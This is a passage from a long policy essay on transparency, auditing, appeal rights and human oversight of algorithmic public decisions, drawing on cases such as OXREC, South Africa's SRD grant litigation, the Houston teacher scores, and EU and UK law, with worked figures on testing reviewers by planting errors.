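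In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet conceded that algorithm registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025). The justice ministry reports that its high-risk systems and high-impact algorithms have been in the register since the end of 2025. OXREC was not in the register when the inspectorate did its research.

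*UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the website of the OECD's AI policy observatory, reports that the UK had published 125 algorithmic transparency records. Government departments met a target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by that March, but the target excluded the public bodies attached to those departments. Australia instead requires agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many as hard to find or uninformative.

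Even a complete register mainly helps people decide where to look. An entry for OXREC, for example, would presumably have described the published formula, but the software applied a different one.

### Auditors in place of the public

OXREC is a good example for those who think openness to auditors can replace openness to everyone. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) sets out the argument. Citizens in a democracy are entitled to hold public authorities to account, but many lack the time or skill to examine software. They can exercise this right indirectly, through a legislature that gives auditors the power to question an agency and courts that can impose sanctions. Company accounts are checked in much the same way, since the law requires an audit and the state can punish both the company and the auditor.

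Loi and Spielkamp set three conditions for auditing: auditors must have a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, somebody must be able to impose sanctions, and the auditors must answer to the public. They add in a footnote that such arrangements in finance "often fail, sometimes spectacularly". Oversight also failed in government with Robodebt, where an official intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017 and the scheme continued until 2019.

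Truthful answers may not be enough for an audit. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a personnel officer in a public agency who ranks candidates with software that does not suit the job in question. Because she was poorly trained, the software seemed to her the fairest and most accurate method available, and she honestly says so. They argue that no reasonable person should accept this answer as satisfactory. If auditors had asked the National Office for Identity Data in 2022 whether its algorithm judged photographs correctly, the truthful answer would have been that the office could not tell. An auditor in that position has to find the right answers independently, which again requires people who know the field.

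Auditors are a good substitute for the public in checking whether software follows a published rule, because they can see the code. They are a weaker substitute when the rule itself is wrong or incomplete. For example, the cleaner knows her wages come late, but an auditor who does not speak to claimants may never learn that hospitals pay late.

### Judging systems by their outcomes

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, proposes examining the effects of opaque systems' decisions instead of asking the systems for explanations. People want explanations so that they can check for fairness, pursue their own goals and spot wider harm to society. Knowing which factor made the difference is often not enough. A lender might refuse a mortgage because the applicant has a short loan history. To judge whether the refusal was fair, the applicant has to know whether the lender values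 a long history as a sign of responsible borrowing or only because it is associated with wealth.

Taylor doubts that an automated system has reasons of this kind, and compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify a political response, whatever happened inside it. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would serve each purpose of an explanation, such as helping a person change her own result.

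For some public decisions this is clearly the better approach, because the outcome is easy to verify. One of the nine Dutch algorithms sends traffic fines to the right address, and a driver who is fined for somebody else's car will usually complain. Anyone with the official photo requirements can check whether a sample of rejected passport photographs met them. Neither check requires an explanation or much expertise.

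Auditors can also compare predictions with later events. If OXREC gives 100 people a 20% risk, about 20 of them should reoffend, and if only 10 do, it has overstated the risk for that group. They can also measure how well the scores separate people who reoffend from those who do not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. OXREC scored 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in a Dutch trial. If the services had repeated such checks on the scores their software produced, they would probably have noticed that prisoners reoffended more often than predicted, and found the swapped formulas years earlier. But the check takes two years and works only for groups, because if one man with a predicted risk of 35% does not reoffend, that does not prove the prediction wrong.

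The standard of correctness is less independent in fraud detection. Since May 2022 the DWP has used a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports estimated savings of £4.4 million. An official has to establish whether a flagged request was fraudulent, so the outcome data are only as reliable as the investigations.

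Comparing outcomes between groups also requires data about the groups. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes evidence from Amnesty International that DWP found bias by age but could not test for bias by race or gender because of how its data systems work. DWP has promised to retrain the model to reduce disparities by age and nationality.

When a benefits claim is refused, there may be no later event to check the decision against. The cleaner borrows money for her rent, and nothing in the housing office's records changes. The refusal counts as an error only once somebody applies the rule on late wages to her claim.

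### AI systems as auditors

Audit offices already use AI in their own work. An issue of the European Court of Auditors' journal (2026) has articles on how AI is shaping the court's audits and on AI "as a thinking partner". A bolder proposal is to let an AI system carry out the second step and re-decide the claims. It could read every file instead of a sample. A capable language model given the statute and the payslips might well detect that part of the cleaner's March pay was for January and February. If it did so reliably, the argument that only people can supply the right answer would be wrong for claims like hers.

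A model that checks an office's decisions would treat the office's habitual mistakes as correct if it had learned from past decisions. A model that applies the statute has a better standard of correctness, but it can only apply that standard to what the file contains. If the office never asked for payslips, the model could not detect an error that only the payslips would reveal.

Agreement between two systems is weak evidence that they are right unless they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each system decides 10% of claims wrongly and there are only two possible decisions. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of claims and both be wrong on 1%. If they learned the same mistakes from the same records, they could agree on every claim and both be wrong on 10%, and an auditor who saw only the agreement might conclude that they made no errors.

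The audit formula also applies to an AI reviewer, so the office would need to know the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates. Measuring them takes cases that experts have decided or written. Preparing these cases is much less work than having experts re-decide thousands of claims every year. The office could manage with a small team, as long as it retested the AI reviewer whenever the law or the model changed and the team still knew enough about housing claims to think of testing the reviewer on late wages.

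## What citizens can check and contest

An audit might uncover the mistake in the hospital cleaner's claim a year later, if the auditors happen to pick her file. She could act on it now, because she has the refusal letter and knows when the hospital paid her. But to get the decision changed, she has to learn that a program scored her claim, understand why the score counted against her, spot the mistake, prove it, and reach someone who can reverse the refusal.

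Suppose the housing office wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and four in five of those who reach each of the five steps get past it. About 328 of them will win. If an explanation helped everybody understand the reason, about 410 would win. If it also let everybody spot the mistake, 512 would win. The other 488 would need something else, such as old payslips, more time, an adviser, or a reviewer willing to look again.

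### Finding out that a program was involved

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. The cleaner doesn't need to know about the program to appeal, since a refusal can be wrong whether an officer or a program made it. But she has less reason to doubt the result if she believes that an experienced officer studied her payslips.

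The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations that make significant decisions about people by automated means alone to tell them so and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". An officer confirmed the cleaner's score, so the housing office could argue that its decision was not fully automated. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies heavily on it.

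Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has applied to significant decisions that an organisation makes about people without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give them information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The article does not specify how detailed the information must be. If the officer spent ten seconds on the cleaner's claim, her involvement was hardly meaningful, but the cleaner cannot know how long the officer spent.

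The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which an official plays a real part. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

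The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out. For systems such as those used in benefits, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so formally it applies already. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so a refused benefits applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 until December 2027.

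### What the EU's top court counts as an explanation

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract for 10 euros a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had assessed her, the agency gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score and the other information she received showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

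A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help it decide what else the agency had to disclose to CK. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to disclose the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether this information was true.

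The EU court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest a decision. The court added that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

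The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so an agency cannot comply by offering any sensible reason that fits the facts. But an explanation that CK can understand may be too short for anybody to verify. A statistician could use the expert's list to recompute CK's score, but most phone customers could do nothing with it. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must disclose them to a court or a supervisory authority, which assesses the claim, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. That court or authority may need its own expert, as the court in Vienna did.

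The case was also slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and the EU judgment came more than five years later. Few people would pursue a phone contract for that long, and the cleaner, who has rent to pay this month, can't wait years for a ruling.

The GDPR guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest an automated decision when the decision rests on a contract or on consent. But when a statute authorises the decision, as is usual with benefits, that statute must provide the safeguards, so citizens' protection depends heavily on how well the legislature wrote them.

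### Trusting a refusal and checking it

Governments also hope that explanations will make people trust automated decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested this with scenarios about a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and suspected welfare fraud, where they have more. Explaining the algorithm raised its perceived trustworthiness more than making it accessible did. Some of the extra trust extended to the human decision-maker. The effects were inconsistent across the two scenarios.

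These experiments are useful evidence against treating published source code as transparency, but they measured trust. A person can trust a refusal more without being better able to tell whether it is correct. The cleaner's letter gives a clear and accurate reason, and if that reassures her, she will not appeal. The same reassurance helps someone whom the office has rightly refused, because it spares her a hopeless appeal.

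An agency could test for this the way researchers test officials, by counting how often volunteers challenge correct and incorrect refusals with and without an explanation. If the explanation reduced both kinds of challenge, it would be reassuring people without helping them tell whether a refusal was correct.

Even a letter that listed every payment would leave the cleaner unaware of the rule. The office could address this by asking in the letter whether any of her March pay was for earlier months. She could answer without knowing the law, but someone who knew the rule would have to think of the question.

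### Advice on how to get a different answer

Agencies will be tempted to use counterfactuals because they are short and easy to generate, and the EU court accepts that one may be enough. But *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes three purposes a counterfactual can serve: helping a person understand a decision, giving her grounds to contest it, or advising her how to get a better result next time.

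In one hypothetical case, a bank refuses a 65-year-old a loan, mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they were five to ten years younger, or if they had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year. They can change only their debt and income, so a program designed to give practical advice will report those instead of age. The applicant then never learns that age was the main reason, which might have been grounds for a legal challenge.

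A similar problem arises in the cleaner's case. The office could truthfully tell her that she would have qualified with a lower March income. If she reapplied in April, when her pay was back to normal, she would probably succeed. But she would have lost a month's support she was entitled to, and the office would still not know about its mistake.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also argue that such advice shifts responsibility onto the person who receives it. They compare it to the advice of a landlord who built with illegal flammable materials and, after a fire, tells the tenants that it would not have spread if they had kept furniture away from the walls and installed fountains. They accept that the applicant is sometimes responsible. If she forgot to send a form, it is right to tell her to send it. The problem arises when the program treats the decision as sound and looks only for things the applicant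 could change.

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk also objects to the power that counterfactual explanations could give the state. If a child-protection system told parents that they must stop drinking, get mental health treatment or move house to keep their child, they would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Caseworkers set conditions too, but parents can question a caseworker and argue their case. Since a decision usually has many counterfactuals, whoever selects the one that parents receive also decides which part of a family's life the state will try to change.

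In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) extend the worry to post-hoc explanations in general. They argue that an explanation can make people seem to control what the system decides about them, so that others blame them for the result, and that developers could exploit this to escape blame. They describe a possibility and do not measure how often it occurs, but something close to it has come up in court in South Africa.

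### Teachers who could not recompute their scores

Even a person who is sure a result is wrong needs evidence. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a commercial program to score teachers by their pupils' progress in tests, and considered the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. Several teachers and their union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial (*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*).

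The teachers knew their scores and had a general description of the method, but the software was a trade secret. The district conceded that no teacher could recompute her score from the information available. Anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and the teacher would have no way to find out. Correcting a mistake was also difficult, because the district would have had to pay to rerun the whole analysis, and correcting one teacher's score might have changed everyone else's.

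The judge reasoned that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy, so he did not order the company to reveal its secrets. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

The court never decided whether any of the scores were wrong. If teachers had been able to recompute the scores, they could have proved any errors in the data or the arithmetic. People who know about schools would still have needed to judge whether progress in tests is a good measure of teaching.

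### A grant appeal that barred new evidence

Applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant could not use the evidence they had. The grant pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month to adults with an income of 624 rand or less. Under rules introduced in 2022, people could apply only online. A program then checked applicants against government databases and their banks' records of how much money they had received.

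In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa found that the bank check treated every deposit as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit might be a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf.

Suppose a man's sister lends him 700 rand for a funeral, and the agency refuses him because his income is too high. If it tells him that the deposit was the reason, he will know that the decision is wrong and can prove it with a message from his sister. But the regulations did not let people submit new evidence on appeal, and the application form had no place for such a document. The government conceded in court that this was too narrow. The judge thought an appeal should be a "complete rehearing of and fresh determination on the merits".

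Both sides also accepted that the government databases were unreliable. The databases still listed people as employed, studying or receiving other support when they no longer were. The judge called it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own records and declared several of the regulations unconstitutional.

The government appealed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the government's counsel argued that refused applicants learn the reason and can then correct their information in the relevant database. This is the shift of responsibility that Lima and colleagues describe, since the explanation leaves the applicant to correct the state's faulty record. The Global Center on AI Governance, an outside organisation advising the court, argued that applicants need "individualised, intelligible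 reasons". Such reasons would help people who receive a bare rejection, but the man with the loan would also need the right to show his sister's message.

Counsel for the campaigners said that people lodge about a million appeals a month and that 99% fail. They also cited sources suggesting that the databases may wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants. These are one side's figures, and a high failure rate does not prove that the appeals process is unfair, because most people who appeal might be ineligible. But if even one appeal in ten deserved to succeed, about 100,000 should succeed each month, and by these figures only about 10,000 do.

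The government's best argument is scale. Its counsel said that the online system reaches 15 million people a month and that staff could never do the same. Reviewing only the appeals would still be a large job, since a million appeals at 20 minutes each would take about 2,200 full-time reviewers. The government could prevent many of the appeals at a much lower cost if it stopped counting loans as income.

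*Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that one of the appeal judges questioned the online-only rule for applicants too poor to buy a phone. The court reserved its judgment. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, when the government told Parliament that it could not finalise its planned replacement for the grant until the court ruled.

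### Whether advisers and tribunals can fill the gap

Citizens can get help from people who have the expertise they lack. A welfare adviser who has helped other hospital staff might ask the cleaner about late wages within minutes. Advisers also still work through claims by hand, so they may know rules that the office's staff have forgotten since the system began processing claims. A capable chatbot might also find the rule if the cleaner thought to show it her payslips and asked the right question, but it could not make the hospital hand over its payroll records or reverse the refusal.

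Pamuk is wary of expert intermediaries. Most people cannot use raw information about a model until somebody interprets it, and the AI specialists who can do so often work for the companies that build the systems. These specialists can choose what to emphasise and what to leave out, and the public cannot easily hold them to account. This concern seems right about specialists who explain the model, but a welfare adviser is in a different position, because she works for the claimant and mostly needs to know the law and the claimant's circumstances.

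Some disputes are expensive because they need both kinds of expert. A union supported the Houston teachers. A think tank and a campaign group brought the South African case, with lawyers from the Socio-Economic Rights Institute. The cleaner has no such support, and an adviser can help her only if she asks before the appeal deadline.

Unlike an adviser, a tribunal can change the result. To catch the mistake in the cleaner's claim, its members need to know the rule on late wages, or at least have time to look up the scheme's rules and ask her about the payslip. They also need information from outside the system they are reviewing. South Africa's regulations provided for an independent tribunal to hear grant appeals, but it relied on the same kind of database checks that had produced the refusals, so even excellent lawyers could have repeated the mistake.

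Successful appeals are also a poor guide to how often a system goes wrong, because people who are ill, read badly or believe the letter are less likely to pursue an appeal. If a tribunal overturns the cleaner's refusal but nobody changes the program, her colleagues will receive the same refusal.

### Justifying the system to the public

Pamuk therefore proposes a different kind of explanation. She distinguishes five things that a government could justify:

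1. why this decision was appropriate for this person
2. why the decision rule or algorithm is justified
3. why the system aims at a particular measure of success
4. how, and how well, the developers trained the algorithm to achieve it
5. how the system affects society, including who gains and who loses

Counterfactuals and technical transparency mostly concern the individual decision and the rule. Pamuk thinks governments should concentrate on the system's aims, training and social effects, and defend these in moral and political terms the public can understand. In her view, a government may give reasons that not everyone would accept, such as its own party's values, as long as citizens can question those reasons and hold it responsible.

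One of her examples is a US policy, announced in March 2025, of using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups and revoking the visas of those it flags. In the first month and a half, 1,400 revocations were reported. The State Department could explain a revocation by listing the phrases that the program treated as suspicious. But citizens would also need to know why the government considers such posts a good test of support for terrorism, and how many innocent students it is prepared to expel.

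Officials can answer questions like these even if nobody can interpret the model, because the questions concern choices that people made. This is an advantage over individual explanations. South African law already requires something similar for social and economic rights. The High Court quoted an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that when someone challenges a government's policy, the government must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice.

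But a justification of the whole system would not help the cleaner pay her rent. The housing office could defend its income limit very well in public and still have forgotten about late wages. A justification can also be false. The Robodebt proposal to the Australian Cabinet wrongly stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Individual explanations let people check such assurances against what happened to them. A majority may also approve a system that works well for them but badly for a small group, whose members then need rights they can enforce in their own cases.

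A claimant needs to see the facts and the rule that the office applied to her, and the public needs to know why the government chose that rule. In the South African case, the government argued that a broader approach, which did not count every payment as income, could cost up to 60 billion rand more a year. Voters can debate whether that reason is good enough, but a message telling a claimant that his income was too high would not include it.

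## Legal duties and working methods that keep competent people involved

A claimant who reaches a reviewer still depends on what the reviewer knows. Several governments now require agencies to put competent people in charge of AI systems, but their rules are much vaguer about how those people should stay competent once a system does the routine work. Nuclear power and aviation have dealt with that problem for longer, and a benefits office could borrow some of their methods.

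### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. A housing office that buys its model is a deployer.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, border control and asylum. The Act has no such rule for benefit claims.

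The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. As deployer, the housing office must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The office is otherwise free to organise its own staff.

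*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division. Providers have the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it, which the Act does not adequately address. The duty is also hard to enforce. An officer who has five minutes per claim and whose manager counts her overrides may know about automation bias and still approve whatever the system recommends.

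None of these duties applies to a benefits office until December 2027. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, only one of the expected standards had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated that month. Models already on the market get a further grace period unless their design changes significantly. The original Act set an August 2030 deadline for existing systems intended for public authorities, so an old fraud model could run for years before anybody has to show that its overseers are competent.

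The amendment also rewrote the Act's rule on "AI literacy", which covers staff who work with any AI system. Employers must support their staff in developing AI literacy but do not have to guarantee "any specific level". An officer who understands AI well may still not know that late wages belong to earlier months.

### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

Under UK data protection law, the rules that apply to a decision depend partly on whether a human was meaningfully involved. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, draft guidance on automated decision-making from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, lists three conditions that together give a person the Article 22C rights: a system makes a decision about them, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and there is no meaningful human involvement. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the equivalent provision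 for law enforcement, uses the same test.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement while the agency is making the decision from human intervention, which is a later review at the affected person's request. An officer confirmed the cleaner's score, so the cleaner's right to intervention under Article 22C depends on whether the officer's check was meaningful.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, cites European guidelines that require the reviewer to have "the authority and competence to change the decision". It also lists what persuaded an Austrian court that a system's decisions were not solely automated. The agency using the system had trained its advisers to make independent assessments, and they routinely scrutinised the results and discussed them with the people concerned. The agency also kept records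 and offered an independent review.

*ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) describes the ICO's 2019 suggestion that the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Proof of assessment matters because a careful officer and one who never opens the file will both agree with an accurate system most of the time. Reviewers also need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

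The law used to prohibit most significant decisions made by machine alone, which gave public bodies a strong reason to involve a person before the decision. Shoosmiths point out that the 2025 reform lifted most of this prohibition, except for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. An agency that once needed an officer to comply with the law can now decide without one and offer a review afterwards. That could be more honest than having an officer confirm the machine's decision in ten seconds, since the claimant would at least have the Article 22C rights. But the officers who used to decide claims would then see only the ones that people challenge.

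The details remain unsettled. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the draft will inform a statutory code of practice. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

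### An official who signs what a machine recommends

Ordinary public law applies to decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved, but Article 22C does not. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that a duty from a 1970s dispute over schools covers these decisions.

The council of Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. A newly elected council decided to keep them, which meant selecting pupils within a few months. Teachers threatened not to cooperate, and the education secretary ordered the council to go back to the earlier plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether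 the council could run a reasonable selection without their cooperation.

Huq applies this to an official who receives a recommendation from an AI system. If the recommendation materially influences the decision, the official should examine whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How thorough this examination must be depends on the statute and on how heavily the agency relies on the system.

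The duty is weaker than it sounds, because later judgments leave it mainly to the authority to decide what to look into. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts that this test is strict enough for decisions in which AI plays a significant part, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is strict enough, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more irrational it is not to know whether the system is reliable.

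Huq's argument seems right in principle, because it would be odd if a minister had to ask whether teachers would cooperate but an official could sign a score without asking whether anyone had tested it. But it would do little for the cleaner, because a tribunal can simply find that the office misapplied the rule on late wages. The Tameside duty is more useful where the official has discretion and no single answer is clearly right, as in many child-protection and immigration decisions. The Court of Appeal has said that the wider the discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

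The argument could go further than Huq takes it. Agencies often justify relying on an imperfect system by saying that officers check its recommendations. An agency that relies on this justification also needs to know whether those officers can find errors. If it has never tested them, it would be in the minister's position, aware of a problem but not of whether anyone can handle it. No court has yet required agencies to find this out.

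### Canada, the United States and the missing duty

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government issued in 2019 for its own departments, sorts systems into four levels by their effect on people. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Training requirements also rise with the level, and at the highest level staff must repeat the courses, but the courses only cover how the system works.

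In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test a system before using it, assess its effects, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency that falls short must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum leaves agencies to work out what kind of oversight suits each use, whereas Canada specifies who takes the final decision in serious cases.

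All these regimes require trained or competent people in some form, but none requires an agency to show that its officers can still decide a claim without the system five years after its introduction. Gan and Gan make this criticism of Articles 14 and 26, which do not specify how overseers stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they could do that work if the AI were unavailable. The term "necessary competence" is broad enough for a regulator to read such a duty into it, but until one does, an agency could comply by showing that its officers hold a certificate from a two-day course.

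The American rules for nuclear reactors are far more specific. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Each year, every licensed operator must also pass an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

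### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest way to keep officers practised is to have them decide first. The officer reads the file and records a provisional decision with a short reason before the screen shows the system's recommendation. She can then change her mind, but the record keeps both decisions. An auditor can see how often the recommendation led her to correct a mistake and how often it led her to abandon a correct decision.

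Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, whom Gan and Gan cite, found that making people think for themselves in this way can reduce over-reliance on AI. But the agency loses most of the time it hoped to save. Suppose the housing office decides 24,000 claims a year, each taking 20 minutes by hand or 5 with the system's help. Deciding every claim by hand first would take about 6,000 extra hours a year, the work of more than three full-time staff.

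The method can fail if officers under pressure enter any answer to get to the recommendation. A manager could detect this from provisional decisions made in seconds. It can also fail if officers defend their first answer, as the child-protection teams in Douglas County usually did when a score contradicted it. When an officer's answer differs from the system's, the office could send the file to a second officer without saying which answer came from the system, so that the outcome does not depend on the first officer's pride or on deference to the system.

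### Deciding the same cases in parallel

De Bruijn and colleagues propose that professionals and the algorithm independently assess some of the same cases. When their judgments differ, the agency investigates why and uses the findings to improve the system or correct the professionals. The officer never sees the recommendation, so a small random sample is enough. A 2% sample of the housing office's claims is 480 a year, which would take 160 hours plus the time to resolve disagreements.

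If a sampled claim is like the cleaner's, an experienced officer approves it and the system refuses it. The office then has to find out which decision was right, and the method is most likely to fail at this step. A manager who assumes the officer made a mistake will record the system as correct and miss the only warning the office would get. If the officer and the system make the same mistake, their decisions agree, so nobody reviews the file.

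People who can settle disagreements between reviewers may also be scarcer than the reviewers themselves. Gan and Gan give an example from academic peer review. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to the AI conference ICLR rose by 59.8% and its list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews, grew by only 31.9%. The average number of submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. An agency that counts only its reviewers could overlook a similar shortage among its senior staff.

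De Bruijn and colleagues also suggest using competing algorithms trained on separately collected data, with a person taking over when the algorithms disagree. That leaves far fewer cases for people to decide. But the researchers acknowledge that the algorithms might all be wrong about the same case. This would happen with the cleaner's claim if none of the algorithms had a field for late wages.

### Planting errors

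Real errors are often too rare, or too hard to confirm, to show whether reviewers can find them, so an agency can plant some deliberately. An expert takes a claim that the office has already verified, changes one thing in the file so that the recommendation becomes wrong, and puts it in a reviewer's queue among sound claims. The reviewer does not know which files are tests. Telling her afterwards what she missed also trains her. Software engineers plant faults to test their checks, and reactor operators practise simulated emergencies for similar reasons.

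Gan and Gan score the reviewers with a standard measure of sensitivity, which counts false alarms as well as errors found:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that she flags. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 5% becomes −1.645. A reviewer who flags the same share of sound and wrong decisions scores 0.

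Suppose two officers each review 100 faulty files and 100 sound ones. The first flags 80 of the faulty files and 10 of the sound ones, which gives a discrimination score (d′) of 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. The second flags 90 of the faulty files and 40 of the sound ones, which gives 1.28 − (−0.25), or 1.53. The second officer catches more errors, but the first is better at telling faulty files from sound ones.

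Testing the same staff with and without the automated checker shows how much the staff and the checker each contribute. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add together. The table uses the organisation with the intermediate checker from their simulation, with a false-alarm rate of 5% throughout. The third row is an invented case.

| | Errors caught | d′ | d′ squared |
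|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Staff with the checker, using it fully | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Staff with the checker, using it badly | 72.0% | 2.228 | 4.96 |
| Target of 90% without the checker | 90.0% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

The checker adds 6.25, the difference between the first two rows. The staff's expertise is worth 2.46 after subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people would contribute. To catch 90% of errors unaided, the staff would need expertise worth 8.31, about 3.4 times as much.

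The agency should also score the checker alone on the same files. If it scores 6.25 by itself but adds only 2.25 to what the staff can do, as in the third row, some of its value is being lost. The staff may be deferring to it when it is wrong, or both may be relying on the same evidence. Part of the gap may also come from the checker showing only "pass" or "fail", without a confidence level. If the checker's own score falls on newer claims, the work has probably changed in a way it cannot handle, and the agency learns this before any breakdown.

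This could supply the proof that the ICO's test of genuine assessment requires, and the evidence Ben Green wants before an agency relies on human oversight at all. But detecting small changes takes a lot of testing. With 100 faulty and 100 sound files, the squared score has a standard error of about 0.8, which is precise enough to show that staff are far from the 90% target. It is too imprecise to reliably detect the loss of expertise in the simulation, which is only 0.37 per period without practice. Even if 20 officers took the test in two successive periods, reading 4,000 files between them each time, a fall of that size could still be chance. An office would do better to compare results over several years.

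Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. If nobody in the office knows the rule on late wages, the test will not include it, and the office could still report excellent results. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted files, or become unusually suspicious if there are too many. The office has to remove every planted file before it leads to a real refusal.

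### A minimum of unaided casework

A benefits office could set a minimum amount of time for deciding claims by hand, like the minimum for reactor operators. Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter is 56 hours, in which a housing officer could decide 168 claims at 20 minutes each. The office would have to decide these claims anyway, which would take 14 hours with the system's help, so the minimum adds 42 hours of work per officer each quarter.

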